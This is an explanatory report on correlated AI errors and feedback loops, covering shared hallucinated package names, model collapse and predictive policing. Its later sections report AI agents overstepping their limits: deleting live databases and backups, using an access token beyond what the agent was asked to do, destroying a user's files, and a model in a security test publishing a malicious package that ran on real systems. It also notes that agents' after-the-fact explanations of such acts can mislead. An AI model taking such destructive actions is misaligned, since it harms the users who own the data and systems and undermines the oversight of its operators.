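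Spracklen and colleagues found that 81 percent of invented package names came from only one of the models they compared. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the main experiment with five newer models from four companies. Between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the packages these models named did not exist, roughly the level of the best commercial models in 2024. Of the 2,282 different names they invented, 104 appeared in the output of all five.

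Those 104 names are under 5 percent of the total, but Churilov's counts imply that they made up about 42 percent of the times a model named a nonexistent package (2,699 of 6,363). Users would therefore encounter the overlap much more often than its share of the names suggests. Churilov proposes that the models learned the same informal names from the same tutorials, or applied the same naming conventions too broadly.

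Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for about six months. In that time, people registered 1 of the 104 names on the final list and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1 percent in both groups. The comparison was too small to rule out that publication had a moderate effect. At least one of the 25 registrations carried malware, but researchers or defenders may have made some of the others. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the test, which the registries had since removed.

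Two researchers registered package names that AI had invented to see who would download them, and nobody was harmed. Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* reports that Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under such a name and counted 30,000 downloads in three months. Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* describes a similar test in January 2026, when Eriksen registered a name that blended those of two real tools. The name had appeared in a batch of AI-written instruction files for AI agents, and people had copied it into 237 code repositories without checking it. After the usual first-day visits from automated scanners, the package still received one to four downloads a day, which Eriksen attributes to agents following the instructions.

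The evidence of a real campaign is weaker. Particle News' *PhantomRaven campaign exploits npm with 126 credential stealing packages* summarizes a Koi Security report on malicious packages with more than 86,000 downloads. The attackers reportedly chose names that language models might recommend. The summary does not establish how many downloads came from real victims, or how many victims got the package name from a model.

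### What financial authorities have observed

Financial authorities have studied firms' reliance on the same models because many banks and investors making the same mistake could destabilize a market. They have documented that use of these models is growing and that a few providers dominate supply, but their accounts of many firms failing together are hypothetical scenarios.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that 75 percent of surveyed firms already used AI. Foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as language models, made up 17 percent of uses. *BoE/FCA*, a summary by the law firm CMS, adds that the three most common outside suppliers accounted for 73 percent of reported cloud providers, 44 percent of model providers and 33 percent of data providers. These figures indicate a possible shared cause of errors, but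 they do not show how many decisions depended on those suppliers or whether firms using the same one made the same errors.

As of April 2026, the Bank of England judged that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk, but that the risk was likely to increase, perhaps rapidly (Breeden, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026). The absence of a known failure is only mildly reassuring, because the authorities see little of what firms do. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, described monitoring as at an "early stage", according to Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025). Limited data made market correlations and dependence on suppliers especially hard to monitor.

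Investment Executive quotes an FSB warning that common models and data "could lead to increased correlations in trading, lending and pricing." The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* describes how a weakness shared by many firms' models could lead all those firms to misprice credit. Participants in a workshop recorded in the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025) concluded that similar models could produce correlated errors even if they came from different vendors. This is the participants' view, not Bank policy, but the HELM and Hugging Face results make the concern plausible.

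The Bank is also developing simulations to learn when AI trading agents might herd, or all buy or sell at once. Agents can herd even without hallucinations, by reacting the same way to accurate news, so a firm could eliminate false outputs and still add to correlated trading.

### A test for shared errors

An organization that uses several AI tools, or relies on one to check another, can test how far they fail together.

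1. List what each tool depends on: the model and version, the vendor, the cloud service, the databases it searches and any instruction files copied from elsewhere. Products with different names may run the same model. A-Team Insight reports that the FSB recommends similar records to supervisors, including reliance on common data and pre-trained models.
2. Give every tool the same real cases, sampled and checked as for a local estimate of the error rate.
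3. For each case, record which tools were wrong and what wrong answer each gave.
4. Count how often all the tools failed, and compare this with the product of their separate error rates.
5. Have people answer some of the cases without AI. If they fail on the same ones, the difficulty of the cases is a likely cause.
6. Put a false statement into a test copy of a shared database and count how many tools repeat it. Do the same for each important shared source.
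7. Repeat the test when a vendor changes its model, since two tools that used to differ may now depend on the same one.

Here is an invented result for 1,000 cases, in which tool A was wrong 50 times and tool B 40 times.

| | Expected if independent | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 2 | 18 |
| Both wrong with the same answer | At most 2 | 15 |

Comparing the two tools' answers would expose the three cases in which they gave different wrong answers, but not the 15 in which they gave the same wrong answer. In total, it would reveal 25 of tool B's 40 errors, or about 63 percent. Someone who assumed the tools' errors were independent would have expected at least 95 percent.

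Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial test for cases without known answers. Each model judges a statement and its opposite separately, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger." A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both statements in the same 6 of 100 pairs, they share an error in at least 6 percent of the pairs. The test misses cases in which both models accept the false statement and reject the true one. With a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, the test detected 30 to 78 percent of the shared errors in their text answers, so a low result does not show that two models are independent.

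The number of cases limits what any of these tests can establish. By the rule of three, an organization would need roughly 300,000 independent cases without a joint failure to support the figure of one in 100,000 for five tools. Few organizations can check that many, so anyone who quotes such a figure has probably multiplied the tools' separate error rates, which assumes the independence that the test was supposed to establish.

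## Finding the feedback loops that strengthen or weaken an error

A model can give many users the same error without a feedback loop. A loop forms when the effects of the error return to the model, where they can influence later outputs. Reinforcing feedback strengthens the error, as when a model learns from articles that repeat its own false claim. Balancing feedback weakens it, as when a customer disputes a wrong bill and the office corrects its records.

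### When a loop settles

Most decision loops contain some steps that strengthen an error and others that weaken it, so one strengthening step is not enough to make the error grow. Whether it grows depends on the product of all the steps' effects, which engineers call the loop gain. Suppose a model doubles a distortion in its training data, its users absorb 40 percent of the distortion in its answers, and the next model learns from what they write. Each round then leaves 0.8 times the previous distortion (2 × 0.4), so the distortion shrinks toward zero. If users absorbed 60 percent, the gain would be 1.2 and the distortion would grow, even though users still weaken it.

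Errors persist even at a gain below 1 because the model keeps producing new ones, and the total can level off at an unacceptable number. If every round adds 100 errors and leaves 80 percent of the old ones (a gain of 0.8), the total goes from 100 to 180 to 244 and levels off at 500, which is 100/(1 − 0.8). It levels off at 2,000 if the gain is 0.95, and keeps growing if the gain is 1 or more.

### The path through people's judgment

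People who work with a model for a long time may come to share its mistakes. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) studied this in experiments with 1,401 people. In the main experiment, participants saw a set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad.

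Fifty people first did the task alone, giving 5,000 answers. The researchers then trained a neural network on those answers, and 50 new people worked with that network.

| Who judged the faces | Share judged "more sad" (correct: 50%) |
|---|---|
| First group, alone | 53.1% |
| Network trained on the first group's answers | 65.3% |
| New group, before working with the network | 49.9% |
| New group, while working with the network | 56.3% |
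| New group, last 50 of 300 trials | 61.4% |

On each trial, the new group answered before they saw the network's answer to the same faces. The table shows those first answers, so the increase came from a learned habit and not from copying.

The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct labels and switched just enough of them to create a 3-point bias, the network's bias was also 3 points. When they used random labels with the same 3-point bias, it classified every set of faces as more sad. If 53 percent of the labels are "sad" and nothing in the faces predicts which ones, always answering "sad" gives the most matches. Similarly, when facts follow no pattern, a model's best guess may be whatever is most common.

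Bias did not build up in the same way between people. Fifty participants who learned from the first group's answers judged 54.8 percent of the sets more sad, which was not significantly different from the first group's share. Another 50 then worked with the second group's answers, and the share they judged more sad went from 50.6 to 51.5 percent, which could easily be chance. People also changed their answer in 33 percent of disagreements with the network, but only 11 percent of disagreements with another person.

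Part of the difference came from the label. The share in the last 50 trials was 55.3 percent when the researchers presented the network's answers as a person's, and 54.6 percent when they presented human answers as an AI's. It was 61.4 percent when they correctly labeled the network's answers as an AI's, so the AI's stronger bias and people's beliefs about AI both seem to matter.

The same feedback can also make people more accurate. In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right, with help from simple algorithms. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised people's average bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points. An accurate one reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. In longer follow-ups with 50 people each, the bias reached 5.0 points and accuracy improved by 3.6 points.

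Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but both had influenced them about equally. Asking reviewers whether a model has affected their judgment is therefore a poor test. Comparing their unaided answers from month to month would be better.

How much of an AI's bias people absorb varies a lot with the task. By the end of the face task, they had taken on about three-quarters of the network's bias, compared with about a fifth of the algorithm's in the longer dot task. The face network had multiplied the original human bias of 3 points by five, so after one pass through the loop, the new group of people had a bias of 11 points. Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network on the new group's answers, so this experiment does not show how far the bias would continue to grow. They also did not test how long the learned bias lasts after people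 stop using the AI.

These were slight biases in quick, uncertain judgments, whereas a hallucination is often a specific claim that a person could look up. In ordinary work, the closest match is a reviewer who sees hundreds of borderline cases from a model that always errs in the same direction. An experiment with an image generator is closer to everyday use. After seeing AI-generated pictures of financial managers, 85 percent of which showed white men, participants picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38 percent of the time, up from 32 percent. Participants who saw abstract patterns showed no increase.

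### The path through the written record

Developers train language models largely on text from the web, and more and more of that text comes from earlier models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) describes what can happen when each generation of models learns from the previous one's output. The models first lose information about rare cases, which the paper calls early "model collapse." In late collapse, their output barely resembles the original data and is often much less varied.

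Three kinds of error can add up from one generation of models to the next. A finite sample leaves things out, a model may be too simple to represent the data, and the training procedure has flaws. Sampling alone can lose rare facts. Suppose a fact appears in one of 1,000 documents, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 new ones. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is 37 percent (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If each generation learns only from the previous generation's documents, a lost fact cannot come back, and the chance of losing it within five generations is about 73 percent. A fact that appears in 100 of the original documents is almost certain to survive all five generations.

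Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, which they trained further on Wikipedia text. Each later generation trained on text its predecessor generated. Without any original data, the models still learned part of the task but predicted real text less well. When each generation also received a random 10 percent of the original data, performance declined only slightly.

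In one published sample, the prompt was about medieval church towers. The model trained on real text described an 18th-century church as dating from the late 19th century. The next generation, trained on that model's output, mentioned a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires, and by the fifth generation the subject had changed to something translated into more than 100 languages. Recursive training made a weak model worse, but the model was making false statements before recursive training began.

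Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that human writing remains on the web when models publish new text. When they kept the real data and added each model generation's output to it, collapse no longer occurred.

A simple calculation shows why this makes such a difference. Suppose each model only has to learn the average of some quantity from equal batches of data. The finite sample causes random error, and each model may also add a constant slant to its output, always in the same direction. The table gives the expected squared random error as a multiple of the first model's, and the slant as a multiple of what one model adds.

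| Training data for each generation | Random error after 10 and 100 generations | Slant after 10 and 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 10 and 100 | 9 and 99 |
| 90% previous output, 10% fresh real data | 4.6 and 5.3 | 5.5 and 9.0 |
| All data so far, real and generated | 1.5 and 1.6 | 1.9 and 4.2 |

With accumulated data, the random error never exceeds about 1.64, even though only 1 percent of the data is real after 100 generations. The slant, however, reaches 6.5 after 1,000 generations and keeps rising very slowly, whereas with a steady 10 percent of fresh data it levels off at 9. Hallucinations that many models share, such as the same invented package name, are closer to a slant than to random error.

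Some of the disagreement comes from what people mean by collapse. If it means that errors grow without limit, the random error in the last row does not count as collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed when its error is much larger than it would be with the same amount of natural data. By this definition, the last row is a severe collapse, because its random error is 1.6 and would be 0.01 if all 100 batches in the example were real.

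By 2026, researchers largely agreed that models trained only on synthetic data collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes this collapse as inevitable. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves a version of this for a simple statistical model and argues that even 1 percent real data changes the outcome.

Studies disagree about the effects of training on a mix of real and synthetic data. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) cites some in which a small share of synthetic data did significant damage, others in which researchers avoided collapse completely, and some in which synthetic data helped. The same share of real data may also protect one kind of model better than another. In an experiment in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), errors built up over the generations despite 10 percent fresh data, whereas the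 language model that Shumailov and colleagues tested with 10 percent original data lost little performance. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) concludes from earlier work that the outcome depends not only on recursion but also on the quality of the first model, the share of real data that developers retain, and how the amount of data changes. Even accumulating data across generations prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

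The overall quality of a model's text may be a poor guide to how often it hallucinates. *SynthSentry* (2026), which proposes a way to detect AI text in training data, cites evidence that recursively trained language models can remain fluent while their factual accuracy declines. Kalai and colleagues' theory suggests why rare facts are vulnerable. If these facts disappear from the training text while people keep asking about them, a model that always answers will get more of those questions wrong.

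### An invented disease

A large amount of real text offers little protection against a false claim about a subject that no real text discusses. Swedish researchers tested this with an invented disease, apparently the one known as "bixonimania." They made up symptoms, a history and scientific papers for it, then put the material online to see how AI systems would respond. The Slovak news channel ta3 reported in *AI naletela na vymyslenú chorobu a rozdávala zdravotné rady* (2026) that leading chatbots treated the disease as real and gave out health advice.

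The error began with a wrong input. The papers existed but their claims were false, so a chatbot that summarized them accurately would still mislead its user. Millions of genuine medical papers would not help much, because there was no reason for any of them to mention that this particular disease does not exist, and the only evidence available on that question was false.

A chatbot can pick up such a claim in training or by searching the web to answer a user's question. Searching doesn't require training a new model, so a false page could affect answers as soon as a search engine lists it.

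The spread of a claim from planted papers to chatbot answers becomes a feedback loop only when somebody puts the claim back into the record, perhaps by citing the papers in a new article after a chatbot has recommended them. The next search would then find both the planted papers and the new article, and the article would look like independent support. Fabricated citations in court filings and official reports can enter the record in the same way.

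Like a planted error in a test of reviewers, the experiment is useful because the researchers knew that the claim was false and where it had started. It shows that a false claim can spread this way, but it does not measure how often accidental errors do, because few of them are backed by a set of scientific papers.

### The path through actions that change the data

A prediction is "performative" if acting on it changes the data that people later use to judge or update it. Predictive policing is the standard example. Police send patrols where earlier records show the most crime. The patrols record more crime there because they are present to see it, so the new records appear to confirm the prediction.

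*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) cites an investigation which found that crime prediction systems such as PredPol disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighborhoods and reinforced biased policing. A system could produce that pattern just by preserving a bias already in its data. Showing that feedback increased the bias would require tracking crime records through several rounds of prediction and patrols, and comparing them with data that patrols do not influence, such as surveys of crime victims.

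Whether a bias grows depends on the rule for assigning patrols and on where the records come from. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but by chance district A has 55 percent of the records in the first round. The table shows district A's share of the records after four more rounds.

| How police assign patrols | Patrols produce all records | Residents report half of the crimes |
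|---|---|---|
| In proportion to recorded crime | 55% | 50.3% |
| In proportion to its square, to focus on the worse district | 96% | 54.8% |

When patrols produce all the records, even the proportional rule never corrects the initial error. Focusing patrols on the worse district turns a small chance difference into near-total concentration there. Residents' reports provide balancing feedback because they do not depend on where the police are. They remove the error quickly under the proportional rule, and just about offset the reinforcement when patrols focus on the worse district.

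Boarding the Chinese ship would have exposed the error about its cargo. Patrols can't as easily disprove a prediction about where crime will occur, because they find some crime wherever they go and nobody records what they would have found in the other district.

*Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) examines a related problem that can occur in neural networks that help control physical machines such as robots. A network learns from data collected while another controller is running the machine. Once the network begins to act, it moves the machine into situations that were less common in those data. Even in a stable system, a network that no longer learns can leave a lasting error. In a simulated exoskeleton joint, limited learning during operation reduced this error, but the network overreacted to passing disturbances when the size of its updates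 was not limited.

A correction can be too strong as well as too weak. If each round corrects 50 percent of the remaining error, the error shrinks smoothly. If each round corrects 150 percent, it overshoots by half the error it was correcting, but the error still shrinks over time. At 250 percent, each overshoot is larger than the error before it. An office would overcorrect in the same way if it reacted to one false alarm by ignoring all alarms, then to one missed case by accepting them all.

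### A model that combines the paths

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, combine people's beliefs and AI training in one model. People get information from one another and from an AI system, and developers retrain the system on what circulates among people. "Distortion" measures how far beliefs or outputs are from the truth. In simplified form, with *e* for the average distortion among people and *q* for the AI's, the values one round later are

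*e*′ = (1 − δ)[(1 − μ)α*e* + μ*q*]

*q*′ = γ*q* + (1 − γ)*e*.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Share of distortion that verification or forgetting removes | 0.2 |
| μ | Share of people's information that comes from AI | 0.3 |
| α | Factor by which sharing among people magnifies distortion | 1.4 |
| γ | Weight of older data in the AI's training | 0.5 |

To find the point at which distortion neither grows nor shrinks, set *e*′ = *e* and *q*′ = *q*. The second equation then gives *q* = *e*, provided γ is below 1. Put this into the first equation and divide by *e*:

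1 = (1 − δ)[(1 − μ)α + μ].

If the right-hand side, *V*, is below 1, distortion dies out. Suppose *e* and *q* both start at 100 or less. The next *e* is at most 100*V*. The next *q* is an average of the old *q* and *e*, so it is at most 100. One round later, *q* includes some of the reduced *e*, so it also falls below 100. The same argument then applies from the lower starting point. If *V* is above 1, the reverse argument shows that distortion grows.

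With the example values, *V* is 0.8 × (0.7 × 1.4 + 0.3) = 1.024, so distortion grows. Raising δ from 0.2 to 0.25 lowers *V* to 0.96, and distortion dies out. Verification is effective in this model because it reduces the distortion people receive from one another as well as from the AI.

The weight of older training data, γ, does not appear in *V*, so changing it cannot turn a growing distortion into a shrinking one. It does affect how fast the distortion grows or shrinks.

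| Verification | *V* | With γ = 0.5 | With γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.20 | 1.024 | Distortion doubles in about 43 rounds | Doubles in about 94 rounds |
| δ = 0.25 | 0.96 | Distortion halves in about 25 rounds | Halves in about 61 rounds |

A round has no specified length in the model. 43 rounds would take more than 21 years if each round is the six months between two model releases, but about ten months if each is a weekly update of a search index.

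### Does more reliance on AI make the loop less stable?

Bos and Bosi add a filter that removes a share κ of the AI's distortion before it reaches people. In the formula for *V*, the final μ becomes μ(1 − κ). With the original example values, filtering 10 percent is just enough to bring *V* down to 1.

The paper concludes that society needs stronger filtering as it relies more on AI, when α(1 − δ) is below 1. But under that condition, no filtering is needed. Without a filter, *V* is a weighted average of α(1 − δ) (its value with no AI) and 1 − δ (its value with only AI). If both are below 1, so is *V*. The formula for the required filter then gives a negative number, which the paper replaces with zero.

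Filtering is needed only when α(1 − δ) is above 1 and reliance on AI is low enough that *V* stays above 1. In those cases, more reliance reduces the filtering needed. The table uses δ = 0.2 and α = 1.4.

| Reliance on AI (μ) | *V* without a filter | Filtering required |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.088 | Even a perfect filter is not enough |
| 20% | 1.056 | 35% |
| 30% | 1.024 | 10% |
| 40% | 0.992 | None |

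This is no reason to think that relying on AI is safe. In the model, people magnify one another's distortion by 1.4, while the AI passes on a mere average of what it learned. Replacing human conversation with AI therefore looks beneficial by assumption. An AI that magnifies distortion, as the face network did, changes the result. If it multiplies what it learns by a factor β, then

*V* = (1 − δ)[(1 − μ)α + μβ],

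and more reliance raises *V* whenever β is greater than α. With β = 2 and δ = 0.25, *V* is 1.185 instead of 0.96.

More reliance could also do harm by making people check less. If μ rises from 0.3 to 0.4 while δ falls from 0.25 to 0.19, *V* rises from 0.96 to just above 1. Bos and Bosi consider this in a second part of the paper, where people choose how much effort to put into verification. There, effort falls when people use AI more and when the AI gets worse, because a distorted environment makes checking harder or less rewarding. Dell'Acqua's recruiters, by contrast, put in more effort when the AI was worse. If people generally respond like that, a decline in the AI's quality would produce some balancing feedback that this part of the model lacks.

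The model also has no term for new hallucinations. The AI starts with some distortion and then only mixes it with what people believe, so distortion vanishes when *V* is below 1. If the AI instead added a fixed amount of distortion every round, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.25, the distortion among people would settle at about 11 times that amount. Raising δ to 0.3 would lower this to about four times. Extra verification is therefore worthwhile even in a loop that is already stable.

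### What a model without measurements can show

Bos and Bosi do not estimate any of their parameters from data. Their model can show which combinations of parameter values would make small errors grow, and which quantities somebody would have to measure to find out whether they do. It provides no evidence that the real information system is on either side of the threshold. In the example, the difference between growth and decline was 5 percentage points of verification, but in the earlier test with 100 planted errors, the range of uncertainty for a single office's catch rate was 19 points.

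The social amplification factor α needs particular scrutiny because distortion can grow in this version of the model only if α is above 1. At α = 1, *V* equals 1 − δ. The paper's appendix derives the equations by assuming that people average their neighbors' beliefs with the AI's output and the truth. By the paper's measure of distortion, such an average is never further from the truth than its parts are on average, so averaging alone cannot produce an α above 1. Bos and Bosi attribute the extra amplification to repetition, resharing and ranking algorithms. This explanation is plausible for a viral rumor but much less so for a dull false claim in an accounting file.

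The equations are also linear, so doubling the distortion always doubles its effect. The paper justifies this only as an approximation for beliefs close to the truth. The model can therefore describe how a small error begins to grow, but not where the growth ends. Real growth may stop when people stop believing the source, or when everyone who would believe the claim already does.

Linear models also leave out loops that recover from small disturbances but not from large ones. *First-Order Recoverability Collapse in Self-Referential Information Decoders* (van Rooyen, 2026) models a system in which unverified outputs create more work for the people or programs that check them. Suppose an office can check 100 outputs a day and receives 90 new ones, and each output it fails to check creates 1.5 further items the next day. The office can catch up only if it misses fewer than 20 outputs in a day.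 If it misses 10, the next day brings 105 items, so it misses only 5 and then catches up. If it misses 30, the next day brings 135 items, the day after brings about 143, and the backlog keeps growing.

Getting back to normal can require much more than undoing the original cause. In this example, an office that misses 100 outputs in a day has to cut new work from 90 to below 50 before the number it misses starts to fall. Once it misses 200, even stopping all new work is not enough. Van Rooyen found a similar sudden collapse and slow recovery in simulations and in an experiment on a real computing pipeline. Van Rooyen built the feedback into that experiment, so it confirms what such a loop does but does not show how common these loops are.

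### Measuring a loop in practice

An organization can look for feedback loops by extending its process map past each use of an output. It should check whether the result can enter the model's training data, a database the model searches, the examples used to train new reviewers, or the records that determine where people look next.

Following a known group of errors gives a better estimate of the gain than counting all errors every month. In the earlier example with 100 new errors per round, the total rose from 100 to 180 to 244 even though the gain was only 0.8. Somebody who saw only the totals might conclude that errors were multiplying. Following the first 100 errors would have shown 80 in the next round and 64 in the round after that.

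Suppose an organization finds 200 false entries in a database and, one update later, counts 170 false entries that are either left over from the original 200 or derived from them. The estimated gain is 0.85. If the entries were independent, the 95 percent interval would be roughly 0.72 to 0.98, which barely excludes growth. Copies of the same claim tend to spread together, so the true uncertainty is greater. If people are using the database, it would be irresponsible to leave all these errors in place just to observe them, so the organization should correct the live version and track the errors in a test copy.

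An organization also needs information from outside the loop, such as documents from before the model was in use, a few reviewers who work without AI, or a small number of inspections at randomly chosen places. Without such a comparison, it cannot tell whether the model is becoming more accurate or whether users, records and targets are increasingly adapting to the model's mistakes.

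## Limiting what happens before anyone can intervene

Measuring a feedback loop takes several rounds, but some errors do all their damage in the first round. This can happen when an output directly triggers an action, such as when an AI agent (a model that can operate other software) sends a payment or deletes a file. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that a false statement that a chatbot's user could have corrected or ignored then becomes a lasting change outside the conversation.

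Speed and volume take away the time people would otherwise have to notice a mistake. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a developer's claim, made in a since-deleted Reddit post, that Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code erased 48,218 files in that time. At that pace, someone who stopped it after ten seconds would still have lost nearly 4,700 files. An agent's access determines how far beyond its task the damage can reach, and an irreversible early action limits what later steps can repair.

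### Tight and loose coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who analyzed industrial accidents in the 1980s, distinguished tightly coupled systems from loosely coupled ones. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack, so a fault in one part soon affects the next. A loosely coupled system allows delays, changes in the order of steps, and substitutions. Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both tightly coupled and so complex that failures combine in ways nobody expected.

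Suppose an office uses a model to read invoices, and on Monday the model enters $12,000 instead of $1,200. A clerk pays all invoices on Friday. If one looks odd, the clerk can call the supplier or hold the payment for a week. This process is loosely coupled, mainly because it is slow. Nobody designed the four-day wait as a safety measure, so a manager who introduces instant payment to save time may remove the office's best check on errors without realizing it.

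In October 2025, Amazon's cloud service, AWS, had a tightly coupled failure that did not involve AI. AWS traced it to a hidden defect in the software that automatically manages DNS, the internet's address directory. For almost three hours, customers and other Amazon services in one region could not make new connections to the DynamoDB database. The database recovered at 2:40 a.m., but the knock-on effects lasted about 11 more hours. New virtual servers failed to start until 10:36 a.m., and some had connection problems until 1:50 p.m.

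### Counting the actions before a stop

An organization can estimate its exposure, the number of actions a faulty process takes before somebody stops it:

exposure = action rate × detection delay.

The delay includes both noticing the fault and stopping the process. At 20 actions a minute, a 30-minute delay gives an exposure of 600 actions. The table shows how different limits change that figure.

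| Limit | Calculation | Actions that take effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 × 30 | 600 |
| Cap: the process pauses after 100 actions until a person releases more | Fixed | 100 |
| Waiting period: each action takes effect after 20 minutes unless someone cancels it | 20 × (30 − 20) | 200 |
| Waiting period of one hour | Delay is shorter than the wait | 0 |
| Staged release: the new system handles 5% of cases for the first hour | 1 × 30 | 30 |

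A cap works even if nobody notices the fault, but it also interrupts correct work. This process would reach the cap every five minutes, or 96 times in an eight-hour day, and a person who has to release the next 100 actions each time will probably stop looking at them. A waiting period helps only if somebody can find and cancel the pending actions.

Staged release relies on people noticing the fault just as quickly when it affects fewer cases. If an office learns of errors only from complaints, and one wrong action in 600 leads to a complaint, the first complaint would arrive after about ten hours at one action a minute. By then the new system would have been handling every case for most of the day.

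An agent that gets 2 percent of its actions wrong will make about 12 errors in 600 actions, but one that is mistaken about its environment may get all 600 wrong.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a security test in which a model was told it had no internet access. The model did have access, and it published a malicious package on the software registry PyPI. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's security software removed it.

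A limit on the number of actions can also fail, because a single action may delete an entire database. In such cases, the limit has to apply to what an action affects, such as the number of records or the amount of money. Amazon planned a limit of this kind after its outage. InfoQ (2025) quotes the company as describing a "velocity control mechanism", which would restrict how much capacity a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers, can remove when servers appear to have failed.

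### The false Associated Press tweet

Markets reacted to a single false claim within minutes, years before language models were widely used. On April 23, 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report two explosions at the White House and an injured president. They sent the tweet at 1:07 p.m., according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013). The S&P 500 stock index fell 0.93 percent in three minutes, briefly erasing $136.5 billion of its companies' value (Reuters' *SEC's Gallagher says agency looking into bogus AP tweet*, 2013). The Dow Jones index dropped from 14,697 to 14,554 and quickly recovered, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013).

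At 1:12 p.m., five minutes after the tweet, the Associated Press (2013) announced that it was false. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* adds that the agency posted the correction from another account and that the White House also denied the report. The claim had never appeared on the agency's news wire, so subscribers could check it there. The false tweet stayed up well after the correction, until Twitter suspended the hacked account after about 15 minutes and 4,000 retweets.

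How much computers contributed to the fall is less clear. Gandel (2013) reported that the fall added to existing worries about high-speed trading programs. A trader quoted by Carrier Management (2013) blamed the fall on high-frequency traders canceling their orders. If that is right, programs helped cause the fall by withdrawing orders, since even modest sales push prices down when few buyers remain.

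The market could recover quickly because prices can move back and the White House could easily show that nothing had exploded. A false claim about a ship's cargo is much harder to disprove in five minutes. The recovery also did not reverse the sales people had made near the bottom. The $136.5 billion measures a momentary fall in prices, not what investors lost.

### Agents with a false picture of their environment

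In early 2026, two AI agents deleted live company databases, and both operators published their own accounts.

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (alexeyondata, 2026), Alexey Grigorev describes using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a "state file" listing the ones it manages. Grigorev had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform started building everything again. He noticed, stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

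Grigorev then copied the old state file to the new computer. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current file with it without Grigorev noticing, so the list now included the live platform for his online courses. The agent said that deleting through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler" and ran a command that destroys everything on the list. The command erased two and a half years of course data and the automatic backups. Amazon found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours later.

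Grigorev was watching, but he let the command run because the agent's reasoning seemed logical. The agent had earlier advised him to keep the new website separate from the course platform, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

The second case happened at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane, 2026) is its founder's account. An agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a separate copy for testing. When a credential did not match, the agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. It used an access token from an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it allowed far more. The volume held the live database and its backups. Deleting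 it took nine seconds, and the next morning customers arrived at rental firms that could not find their bookings.

An assessor can separate false belief from disobedience by asking whether the action would have been acceptable if what the agent believed had been true. If Grigorev's state file had listed only duplicates, the agent would have done what he asked. In the PocketOS case, the agent would have deleted something nobody had asked it to delete even if the Railway volume had held only test data, so the false belief made the harm much worse but was not the only fault.

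The agent replied to Crane that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken a rule against destructive commands. The rule it quoted was about commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code, so the agent arguably went against the rule's purpose more than its wording.

Such explanations are weak evidence, because the model writes them after the event. Even reasoning written during the event can mislead. In July, Anthropic attributed the malicious package to the model's false belief that the real internet was part of a simulation, because the model had repeatedly written this. In September, Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs on that basis. Its researchers had rerun parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model still took harmful actions, stopping only when the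 evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the model's conduct to biased reasoning and recklessness. Correcting the facts and rerunning the task is a better test than asking for an explanation, because it shows whether the false belief led to the action.

Checking the actual state of a system just before a destructive step can keep an agent from acting on mistaken assumptions. In a 2025 case recorded as *Incident 1178* in the AI Incident Database, Google's Gemini CLI reportedly failed to create a folder, continued as though the folder existed and destroyed a user's files. One command would have shown that the folder was missing. An agent that disobeys instructions needs limits it cannot override, such as a token that can only manage web addresses.

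A limit on an action has to cover every way of taking that action. Railway's dashboard already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the API that the agent used deleted the volume immediately. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to the API and recovered PocketOS's data.

### When a late correction causes swings

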